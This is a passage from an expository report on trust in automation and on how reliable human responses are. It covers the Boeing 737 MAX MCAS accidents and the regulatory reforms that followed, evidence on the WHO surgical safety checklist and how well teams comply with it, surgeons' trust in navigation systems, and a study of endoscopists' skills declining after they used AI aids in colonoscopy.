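| Airspeed and altitude alerts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Boeing ranked the failure as major | Landed safely | Crashed, killing 189 | Crashed, killing 157 |

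Boeing had another chance to reconsider the ranking in March 2016, when it decided to revise how MCAS behaved at low speed. Pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the ranking as it was.

US rules required alerts to be easy to detect and understand, even when several occurred at once. Manufacturers also had to consider warning cues and the corrective action a failure would require. But the NTSB found that the FAA gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts when judging whether pilots would respond correctly.

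### How three crews responded

The first crew to face the problem were flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. They countered several movements of the stabiliser before they noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

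On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air 610 also countered the early movements. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have stopped MCAS, then retracted them. MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times over the next six minutes, and the crew didn't fully correct the last few movements.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 came closer to the response Boeing had assumed. On 10 March 2019, they discussed the cutout switches after MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, and the flight data are consistent with the crew using them soon afterwards. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold its nose up. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the trim motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the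 nose dropped.

Part of Boeing's first assumption held, because both accident crews initially countered MCAS with the ordinary trim switches. But they did not immediately recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for it. Boeing had expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, and the crews were dealing with several other alerts at the same time.

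### Pilots could not trust a function they didn't know about

*Flying* reports that Boeing left out specific training on MCAS because it expected pilots to treat a malfunction as familiar runaway trim. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS either. A pilot who didn't know MCAS existed could trust the 737 as a whole, or its trim system, but could not trust MCAS too much or too little. A questionnaire about her trust in the aircraft would not have revealed the problem.

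A description of MCAS would have given pilots a basis for deciding how much to trust it. If they had known that one sensor could trigger it, they would have had reason to doubt it when the two sides of the cockpit showed different readings. Knowing that it operated only with the flaps retracted might also have prompted the Lion Air crew to leave them extended.

Boeing and the FAA made a poorly calibrated judgement about pilots. They relied on a response that Boeing had tested with clear symptoms, although the same fault could produce a much more confusing situation. Collision-avoidance advisories also show why such a response needs testing. Radar studies found that many pilots responded to these advisories more slowly or weakly than the system was designed for.

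### The rule on usable cockpits

European and US rules already addressed whether pilots could use cockpit equipment safely. Europe's rule, CS 25.1302, dates from 2007, and the US equivalent, 14 CFR 25.1302, took effect in July 2013. Both require manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely perform the tasks associated with equipment intended for their use. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and it must allow crews to intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

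A manufacturer generally has to meet the rules in force when it applies for certification. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, when the European rule was in force but the US one was not. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, Boeing could meet older requirements for some parts it had not significantly changed.

But the rule could have missed MCAS even if it had applied in full, because it focuses on equipment that crews use. MCAS worked in the background and had no control or display of its own. The part of the rule on managing errors also excludes "skill-related errors associated with manual control of the airplane", and MCAS operated only in manual flight.

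A committee advising the US Department of Transportation identified similar weaknesses. Abbott reports that the committee asked the FAA to consider removing this exclusion and to ensure that manufacturers assess how crews interact with automation that operates in manual flight. Guidance at the time recommended considering human factors when a system was new, complex or integrated with others. Boeing had developed MCAS as an extension of an existing trim system, which may have made it seem to need less scrutiny. The committee wanted human-factors analysis for every safety-critical function that a design change affects.

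### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16:

- The first three concern existing assumptions. The FAA should require Boeing to reassess the MAX with all the alerts that might accompany a failure, require the same for other US-certified airliners, and encourage foreign regulators to consider doing so too.
- The next two call for better methods of testing whether pilots recognise and respond to failures as manufacturers assume, and for rules that make manufacturers use them.
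- The last two call for standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent problem when several alerts sound, and for a requirement to install these systems on airliners.

A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that manufacturers had no way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but said they were still not commonly used in certification.

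### What had changed by 2026

The FAA approved changes to the MAX's design and pilot training in November 2020, and US airlines began flying it again soon after. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per high-angle event. These changes address much of what the NTSB wanted for the MAX itself.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* says it requires safety assessments of new and derivative flight control systems to consider realistic pilot responses to alerts. The Act also provides for human-factors research and training. Several of its reforms are in place:

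- Since late 2021, airline pilots with varying levels of experience have taken part in the FAA's evaluations of new airliners, according to FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. These evaluations help to determine how much training pilots need, but do not necessarily test the assumptions behind a failure's rank.
- FAA's *N 8110.120* sets out a requirement for manufacturers to disclose changes that would materially alter the safety information they have already submitted. This could cover a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS in 2016.
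- Since 27 December 2022, the FAA has been unable to certify a new airliner unless its alerting system helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. U.S. Code's *Title 49* exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. It also sets deadlines for adding approved safety enhancements to MAX aircraft, which run from the date the FAA certifies the 737-10.

The provision on pilot response times would address the MAX's central problem most directly. Before the FAA could certify a new or modified airliner, the manufacturer would have to show that it had used realistic response times, based on test data or other technical validation. But under the U.S. Code, this restriction begins only after the FAA issues certain regulations.

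There is little public sign that the FAA has issued them. Abbott said in February 2021 that the FAA was starting a review of research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. Nolen (2023), in *Implementation and Oversight of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, told the Senate that the FAA had completed a "preliminary review" of its assumptions about pilot response. But the FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a guidance list updated in September 2025, includes no document specifically about response times. It also still lists the original guidance on 25.1302, which the international panel had asked the FAA to update. The list isn't conclusive, because it also includes at least one document that the FAA had already replaced.

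The FAA finished its general update of the safety-assessment rules with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which requires aircraft to give crews the information they need to correct unsafe conditions "in a timely manner". It also requires designs to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards, but the previous rule was much the same. Canada's regulator suggested defining major and hazardous failures partly by how hard pilots have to work to keep control. The FAA declined because the definitions already covered crew workload and matched Europe's.

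The 2024 rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from 2019. In one from 2014, three years before the FAA certified the MAX, the NTSB asked the FAA to give its engineers guidance and training to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA published guidance in response alongside the rule.

Work on better tests was still under way at the end of 2025, when the General Aviation Manufacturers Association published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*. The choice of pilots matters because they differ in how well they cope with multiple alerts. Clint Balog, a specialist in human performance, told the Daily Herald that some pilots can stay focused however many warnings they receive.

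### Would better training have been enough?

People who blame poor training can point to the Lion Air crew who faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely at their destination. The runaway-stabiliser procedure already existed, and the Ethiopian crew would have had a better chance of keeping control if they had fully trimmed the aircraft before disconnecting the trim motor.

The NTSB report doesn't settle whether the accident crews flew as well as they should have. The NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Better training might well have saved one or both flights.

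But the safe landing is weak support for Boeing's assumption, because that crew did not respond immediately either. They first countered several movements, and the captain reconnected the motor before disconnecting it for good. Four months before the Ethiopian accident, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and included an instruction to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. A written warning is much less than simulator training, but the accident shows that it was not a reliable fix on its own.

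Training would also have had to be extremely effective to make the original design acceptable. In the earlier example, the fault occurs once every 100,000 flight hours, so keeping crashes within the limit of one per billion hours would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 lose control. And if Boeing had ranked the failure as catastrophic, the 1988 guidance would generally have ruled out a design in which a single sensor could cause it.

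The view that the assumption was wrong is therefore more convincing, and it also explains much of the training problem. Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it assumed they would recognise a malfunction without being told about the system. A simulator test with a faulty sensor and all the alerts it would trigger could have challenged that assumption before the aircraft carried passengers, and given Boeing a reason to change the training and the design.

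## The surgical safety checklist: outcomes, compliance and teamwork

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud during an operation. A few items concern machines, but most concern what team members know and tell each other. Researchers have since compared death and complication rates with and without the checklist, and watched operations to see how teams use it.

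### Three pauses

In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) tells hospitals to put one person in charge of the checklist, often the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area around the patient. This coordinator asks the questions and should not let the team move on until it has dealt with every item.

| Pause | Who takes part | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and the anaesthetist, with the patient if possible | Patient's identity, procedure and consent; allergies; whether the pulse oximeter is on the patient and working |
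| Time out, before the first incision | The whole team | Everyone's name and role; the surgeon's account of critical steps and likely blood loss; antibiotics in the last 60 minutes |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | Needle, sponge and instrument counts; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. If no working oximeter is available, WHO says the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing the operation, unless the patient's life or limb is at risk.

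Pilots also read checklists aloud, and crew resource management teaches them to brief each other and speak up. The surgical checklist combines these practices. The checklist coordinator has a clearer right to stop the team than anyone on United Flight 173 had to stop the captain. WHO expects the list to be far less effective if teams only fill it in on paper, because its purpose is to get people talking.

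### Deaths and complications

Three studies of the checklist reached different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals, four in high-income countries and four in poorer ones. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals that the provincial health ministry had required to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals.

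| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Cases after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 with the full checklist |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

The studies defined and recorded complications differently, so only the changes are comparable. Both changes in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant, as was the fall in complications in Norway. The other three changes could be due to chance.

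### What the eight-hospital study can show

Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether teams took six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients for whom teams took all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably caused much of that improvement, since it includes a question about antibiotics and antibiotics prevent infections.

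At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams took all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did them. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes for the fall in complications. They finished within a year to leave less time for general improvements in surgery to affect the results. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them. Complications still fell significantly after they adjusted for whether a data collector was in the room, but the hospitals knew about the study either way. Each hospital also learned of its weaknesses before it introduced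 the checklist, and might have fixed some of them without the checklist.

The study therefore shows that hospitals improved after they adopted the whole programme, but not how much of the improvement came from the list.

### Why Ontario may have been different

If Ontario's fall in deaths was real, it would amount to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but not one as large as in the eight-hospital study, where the death rate nearly halved.

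Ontario's patients had less to gain from the checklist, since about 61% had outpatient surgery and a fifth had eye operations. In the eight-hospital study, the reduction in deaths at the high-income hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not significant either. But the mix of patients can't fully explain the Ontario result, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths even among inpatients or emergency patients, who were at higher risk.

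They also relied on administrative records, which may omit complications. These records showed wound infections in about 0.6% of cases, compared with 6.2% at the start of the eight-hospital study, where trained staff looked for them. With poor records, researchers could miss a fall in complications, but they would be much less likely to miss a fall in deaths.

Like the earlier study, this one had no control group. Surgical results tend to improve over time, so a general trend would probably have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

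A smaller study could have been misleading. Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals. Urbach and colleagues point out that hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them.

Results from Scotland were more encouraging. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review, describes a study of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The study linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative reduction in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care overall is unlikely to explain the reduction. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, other parts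 of which may have helped surgical patients.

### The Norwegian trial

Haugen and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist three to four weeks apart. Because some specialties were using it while others were not yet, the checklist's effect is easier to separate from a general trend.

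But the trial had only five groups, and the mix of patients changed as it went on. Orthopaedic surgery accounted for 33% of operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises this imbalance. The fall in complications remained significant after the researchers adjusted for specialty, type of anaesthesia, urgency and other factors, but they could only adjust for differences they had recorded.

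The review also objects that the main results leave out operations in which teams didn't complete the checklist, over a quarter of all operations after the checklist was introduced. This objection is weaker, because complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, instead of 8.4, when Haugen and colleagues included those operations.

Doctors recorded the complications as part of their normal work and knew whether their specialty was using the checklist. The researchers did not tell them which outcomes the trial would measure. This reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. The trial is still better evidence of cause than the eight-hospital study, though it is weak evidence about deaths.

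### Training the whole team

In 2006, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, began a broader national training programme for operating-room staff that drew on aviation crews' teamwork and communication practices, according to Medical Xpress' *Implementing program for operating room staff emphasizing teamwork* (2010).

Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not. Cardiovascular Business' *JAMA: Training programs linked to lower surgical mortality* says they sampled 182,409 procedures. The annual death rate fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

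The comparison group is an advantage, but the VHA did not choose hospitals at random. Catharine Paddock, writing for Medical News Today, notes that the hospitals most in need of training may have received it first. Both groups finished at 14 deaths per 1,000 procedures, so the trained hospitals must have started at about 17 and the others at about 15. Hospitals with unusually high death rates in one year often improve in the next, even without training.

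A link between the amount of training and the improvement is harder to explain that way. Each additional quarter of training came with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 procedures, as we would expect if the programme worked. But the study tested the programme as a whole, and veterans are not typical surgical patients.

The VHA results may help explain Ontario's. Urbach and colleagues observe that, apart from the eight-hospital study, only programmes with extensive team training or much longer checklists had shown large benefits. Most Ontario hospitals offered some education when they introduced the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training.

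### Compliance on paper and on video

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If teams were ticking boxes without doing the checks, the study would provide little evidence of what the checklist can do.

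*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the checklist records of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room with video of the same operations. A nurse ticked off a local 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The researchers counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right time.

| Item | Said aloud at the right time | Ticked in the record |
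|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign in | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Pulse oximeter working | 1 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Team introductions | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge counts | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |
| Equipment problems | 3 of 36 | 40 of 42 |
| All 28 items, average | 47% | 89% |

(The counts and equipment problems belong to the sign out, which took place in 36 operations on video but 42 according to the records.)

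Staff sometimes did a check without saying so, as they did with the oximeters. They also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early for this to qualify as part of the sign out. The records were therefore better evidence that someone had done these checks than that the team had discussed them. For the patient's identity, the records even understated what the team had done.

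In the video, the median time out lasted about 40 seconds. On average, 77% of those present were paying attention during the time out, compared with 66% at sign out.

These results show that a hospital can accurately report high compliance while its teams leave out many checklist items. Every operation in the Copenhagen study included a sign in and a time out, so that hospital could have reported 100% compliance for both, even though its teams voiced fewer than half the items. Ontario published the share of operations in which staff used a checklist, which could also be high when teams left out items, though the Copenhagen results don't show how many items Ontario's teams covered.

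The gap seen in Copenhagen also appeared in Colorado. Hospitals there described the checklist as standard practice, but trained observers who recorded 854 cases in ten hospitals found shortfalls that varied by specialty (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

A team with a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway, so better survival among patients whose teams completed the checklist doesn't prove that the checklist saved them. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where patients had much lower odds of death after the checklist was introduced, but only if their teams completed all of it. They think this kind of selection probably explains much of the poor results among patients whose teams didn't complete it.

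If poor compliance is blamed for every bad result, then no result can count against the checklist. Compliance was also imperfect in the eight-hospital study, where teams using the checklist still missed at least one of the six safety measures for 43% of patients. A fairer test would assign some hospitals to receive team training, use observers to measure compliance in all of them, and compare outcomes.

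### Scoring teamwork directly

Observers can judge how well a team uses the checklist as well as whether the team uses it. In *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training*, observers noted whether the team completed all the required items, whether everyone was present and whether they took an active part. The paper reports the share of operations that met all three conditions, a much stricter standard than a ticked box in a record.

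That still covers only a few minutes of an operation. Oxford NOTECHS, which surgeons and human-factors researchers adapted from the NOTECHS system for pilots, covers teamwork throughout and keeps much the same four categories. In the original surgical version, observers score the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses separately in each category, from 1 (behaviour that endangers the patient) to 4 (behaviour that other teams should copy), so the 12 ratings add up to a total between 12 and 48.

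Suppose the patient's oxygen reading falls during a keyhole operation. The anaesthetist announces it, but the surgeon carries on without replying. An observer might give the anaesthetist a 4 for situation awareness and the surgeon a 1. The team's total score could easily hide this difference. A team with one rating of 1, two of 4 and nine of 3 scores 36, the same as a team with twelve 3s. Researchers therefore need the separate ratings to judge whether a team was safe.

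Teamwork scores matter more if they predict how well the operation goes. In a small study of keyhole gallbladder operations, Mishra, Catchpole and colleagues found that surgeons with higher scores for situation awareness made fewer technical errors, such as damaging tissue with an instrument. Awareness may prevent errors, but a difficult operation could also cause errors and leave the surgeon less attention for everything else. Skilled surgeons may also be better at both awareness and technique. If the same person scores awareness and counts the errors, hindsight may also affect the scores, as it can with pilots.

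### Recording whole operations

A human observer can miss things, and staff may behave differently with one in the room. The system in Copenhagen, called the OR Black Box, records video and sound from the operating room together with the patient's vital signs and data from surgical equipment, so several people can review the same moment repeatedly. The system had been in use for nearly a year before the study, which gave staff time to get used to it.

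The name "black box" comes from aircraft flight recorders, and *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, a 2025 study of nurses' views, also compares the two. Investigators mostly use flight recorders after something has gone wrong, whereas hospitals use operating room black boxes to study ordinary operations. In that respect, the hospital systems are closer to the audits in which observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights.

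*The OR black box in urology* (2026) cites a median of 20 errors per operation in one system's first year. That number depends on what reviewers count as an error, and few of these errors can have caused serious harm, since complications are much rarer. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (2026), a French survey, says early adopters have reported fewer errors and distractions. Those reports don't establish that recording caused the improvement, because hospitals that choose to record may already take safety more seriously than others.

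Recording also depends on consent. In Copenhagen, staff turned the system off if anyone withheld it, and the researchers had to exclude one operation because the patient changed her mind.

### Does a checklist calibrate trust?

A checklist could help calibrate trust by making a team verify what it would otherwise take for granted. The question about the pulse oximeter prompts a check even when nobody suspects a fault. People in Skitka's flight experiments had no such prompt when the computer missed an event.

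But someone can check a machine and still trust it too much. Suppose two anaesthetists each confirm that the oximeter is working. One thinks its readings are always right, while the other knows that a cold finger can make them unreliable and watches for this. The coordinator ticks the same box for both. The check also happens before anaesthesia, so it won't reveal a clip that slips off an hour later.

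Staff may also trust a completed checklist too much. A surgeon who sees a tick beside antibiotics might assume that the team has discussed them. In Copenhagen, staff ticked that item in 31 operations, but at sign-in they raised it aloud in only five. The researchers did not know whether patients had received the drugs they needed.

To judge whether a team trusted the oximeter appropriately, researchers would need to compare how the team used the readings with how accurate those readings were. With operating-room recordings, they could find each moment when the oxygen reading dropped, see whether the team treated the patient, adjusted the clip or did nothing, and compare the reading with a blood sample if the team took one. Møller and colleagues used their recordings to study the checklist and did not attempt this comparison.

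The sign-out question about equipment problems probably has the most potential of any checklist item to improve calibration. It lets staff tell each other how the machines performed and fix any faults before the next operation. Lee and See identify performance as one of the bases for trust. Teams in Copenhagen raised the question in only three of 36 sign-outs, although some may have said nothing because everything had worked.

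## Navigation and AI aids in surgery and endoscopy

Image-guided navigation shows surgeons where an instrument is inside the patient, and AI aids mark possible growths on colonoscopy video. Researchers have asked surgeons how much they trust navigation and have tested that trust in simulated operations. For colonoscopy, they have also measured how well doctors perform without the AI after a period of using it.

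### How navigation works, and how it drifts

Before the operation, the patient has a scan, usually CT. In the operating room, the surgeon matches the scan to the patient, for example by touching known points on the head with a tracked pointer. This step is called registration. A camera or an electromagnetic sensor then follows the instrument, and a screen shows its tip on the scan. *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues) explains that sinus surgeons often use navigation because they view the sinuses through an endoscope, whose flat image gives no sense of depth.

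*Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery* describes registration errors as the most significant errors in image-guided surgery. It distinguishes the error at the markers used to match the scan to the patient from the error at the target, where the surgeon is working, which can be large even when the marker error is small. For example, if the markers are on the face and the scan is rotated by two degrees around them, the markers will still fit fairly well, but a target 80 mm further back will appear about 2.8 mm from its true position.

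A surgical navigation system's error should ideally be under 1 mm, according to UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), but the actual error seems to be more than 1.5 mm, and some surgeons report more than 3 mm. Little research exists on accuracy in real operations, which makes it hard for surgeons to calibrate their trust because they have no reliable figure to match it to.

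Accuracy can also get worse during an operation if the patient moves or the tracking markers shift. *Registration Sanity Check for AR guided Surgical Interventions* therefore advises surgeons to repeatedly touch known landmarks with a probe and compare the probe's real position with its position on the screen. They need at least three points that are not in a line, because a rotation can leave some points almost where they were.

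Without such a check, a surgeon may not notice the drift, because the image on the screen looks just as sharp when it is 3 mm out. Surgeons also depend on navigation most when they can't tell by eye where they are, which is when they are least able to spot an error.

### What surgeons say about checking

In 2009, Bahner-Heyne, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues published a survey of 213 surgeons from 94 German hospitals. The surgeons considered navigation reliable and generally trusted it. Most said they checked it during long operations, but 42 said they did not check it again after the initial calibration, and seven said they did not check it even before a critical step. Fifteen said they would follow the system if it conflicted with their own judgement.

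The surgeons were confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten expressed doubts. The survey can't show whether that confidence was justified, because people's answers may not match their behavior. In NASA's false-warning experiment, for example, pilots' questionnaire answers didn't match what they had done in the simulator. Heads of department also chose which surgeons received the survey, so careful users may have been more likely to receive it.

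Bahner-Heyne and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require the checks instead of leaving them to each surgeon. This is sensible even if most surgeons are well calibrated, because a check takes little time and one unnoticed error near the eye or brain could do serious harm.

### A drill that stops itself

Ordinary navigation only provides information. Manzey, Maria Luz and their colleagues also studied navigated control, in which the computer stops the drill when it reaches the edge of an area that the surgeon marked as safe on the scan. Participants performed a simulated mastoidectomy, an operation to remove infected bone behind the ear without damaging the facial nerve, a large vein and other nearby structures. They drilled into artificial bone with sensors in most of these structures, so the computer could record injuries.

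In the first experiment, 14 medical students and recent graduates did the operation once by hand and once with navigated control. None of them had done it on a patient. Partway through, the researchers interrupted them to ask about the anatomy and their progress.

| | By hand | With navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
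| Reported workload, out of 20 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Reported frustration, out of 20 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Reaction time on a second task | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Correct answers about anatomy, out of 3 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

All three injuries were to the large vein, which the researchers had placed in an unusual position. Three injuries are too few to establish that the navigation system prevents them. Even if it made no difference, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three happened in operations done without it. But an experienced surgeon who didn't know which method each participant had used also judged complications less likely after the navigated operations, and participants' heart rates rose less during those operations.

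Many of the drawbacks seem to have come from false alarms. The drill also stopped for technical reasons, such as when the camera lost sight of it. Participants couldn't immediately tell these stops from real ones, so they had to look up from the microscope and check the screen. The extra checking was therefore a response to interruptions and doesn't show that participants distrusted the navigation itself.

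The experiment also couldn't show whether the surgeons trusted the navigation system too much, because the researchers didn't plant any errors in the position on the screen. A navigation test modelled on Muir and Moray's faulty pump would shift the scan by a few millimetres partway through and record how many surgeons noticed before they drilled into a critical structure.

The same group later tested qualified surgeons. Seven experienced surgeons did better work with navigated control but were slower and reported a higher workload. Another 18 tried both navigated control and a less automated version that gave distance information without taking over the drill. The less automated version had the same benefits for safety and stress while adding less time and workload.

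Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) reviewed the literature in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*. They found that systems that only inform the surgeon and systems that intervene both seem to make surgery safer, but those that intervene can make it slower and more demanding.

### Does practising with navigation prevent learning?

The surgeons in the German survey didn't think navigation was eroding their own skills, but they worried that novices who trained with it would not learn to find their way without it. Manzey's group tested this with 21 medical students. Ten practised the mastoidectomy by hand in five sessions, and 11 practised with navigated control. All of them did the operation by hand before and after the training.

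Both groups improved. Three students had injured a structure in the first test, but none did in the last. After training, the students who had used navigated control were no slower than the other group and knew as much about the anatomy. Experts rated the other group's work more highly, but the ratings were averaged over the tests before and after training, so they don't show that students learned less by training with navigation.

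The result is only partly reassuring. With 21 students, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect, and five sessions are very few compared with a surgeon's training. The students could also see the bone directly and compare it with the screen. The researchers thought trainees might rely more on navigation in keyhole surgery, where it is harder to orient themselves by eye.

### Trust in surgical robots

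Surgical robots differ in how much they do without the surgeon. With many, the surgeon moves controls at a console and the instruments copy her hand movements. Others carry out a step themselves, such as cutting bone along a planned path, while the surgeon supervises. The self-stopping drill falls in between, because the surgeon moves it but the computer can stop it.

The way to measure a surgeon's trust in a robot depends on what the robot does by itself. If it only copies her movements, she has to trust it to do so accurately, but she still decides every movement. How often she uses it may be a poor measure of her trust, because that may depend more on the hospital than on her opinion of the robot. If the robot cuts by itself, she supervises it much as a pilot supervises an autopilot. Researchers could make it deviate from the planned path and record how soon she stops it.

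There seems to be little work of this kind. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Developing a high-performance patient-to-image registration system for robotic cochlear implant surgery*, Halman measured trust together with accuracy, workload and usability. The system is for registration, and the user guides the robot by hand. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting a system's performance and its users' trust for the same task. Reporting both is necessary for judging calibration but doesn't solve the units problem.

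*Bridging the Translational Gap in Artificial Intelligence for Otology and Neurotology*, a review, concludes that the evidence for ear surgery robots so far supports only feasibility in selected settings. It recommends that validation cover registration accuracy, failure modes, emergency override and surgeon training. Tests of emergency override would be a good way to measure whether surgeons intervene when they should.

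### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Better evidence on how a machine affects its user's skill comes from colonoscopy, a form of endoscopy in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and can remove small growths through it. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI aids that mark suspicious areas on the screen raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

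*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The comparison left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change, while doctors got used to the system.

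The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Not every measure got worse. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per patient in both periods, and found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. If the doctors became less observant, they may mainly have missed smaller or less dangerous growths, but the study was too small to rule out a change in how often they missed more serious ones.

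### Was AI responsible?

Budzyń and colleagues say only that AI "might" reduce detection, and warn that an observational study is open to selection bias and confounding. Once AI was introduced, the trial randomised which patients had it, but it could not randomise whether patients came before or after its introduction. Like the Ontario checklist study, it had no comparison group in which practice stayed the same.

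Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested workload as another explanation. The number of colonoscopies, with and without the aid, rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after. The rise was larger than these figures show, because the second leaves out the first 100 at each centre. Busier doctors may spend less time looking. Inspection time would help settle this, but the researchers do not list it among their data.

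*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between patients as possible causes. Differences in age and sex are the least convincing explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients.

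The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. One possible explanation is that some of those centres had unusually high rates in the three months before they began using AI.

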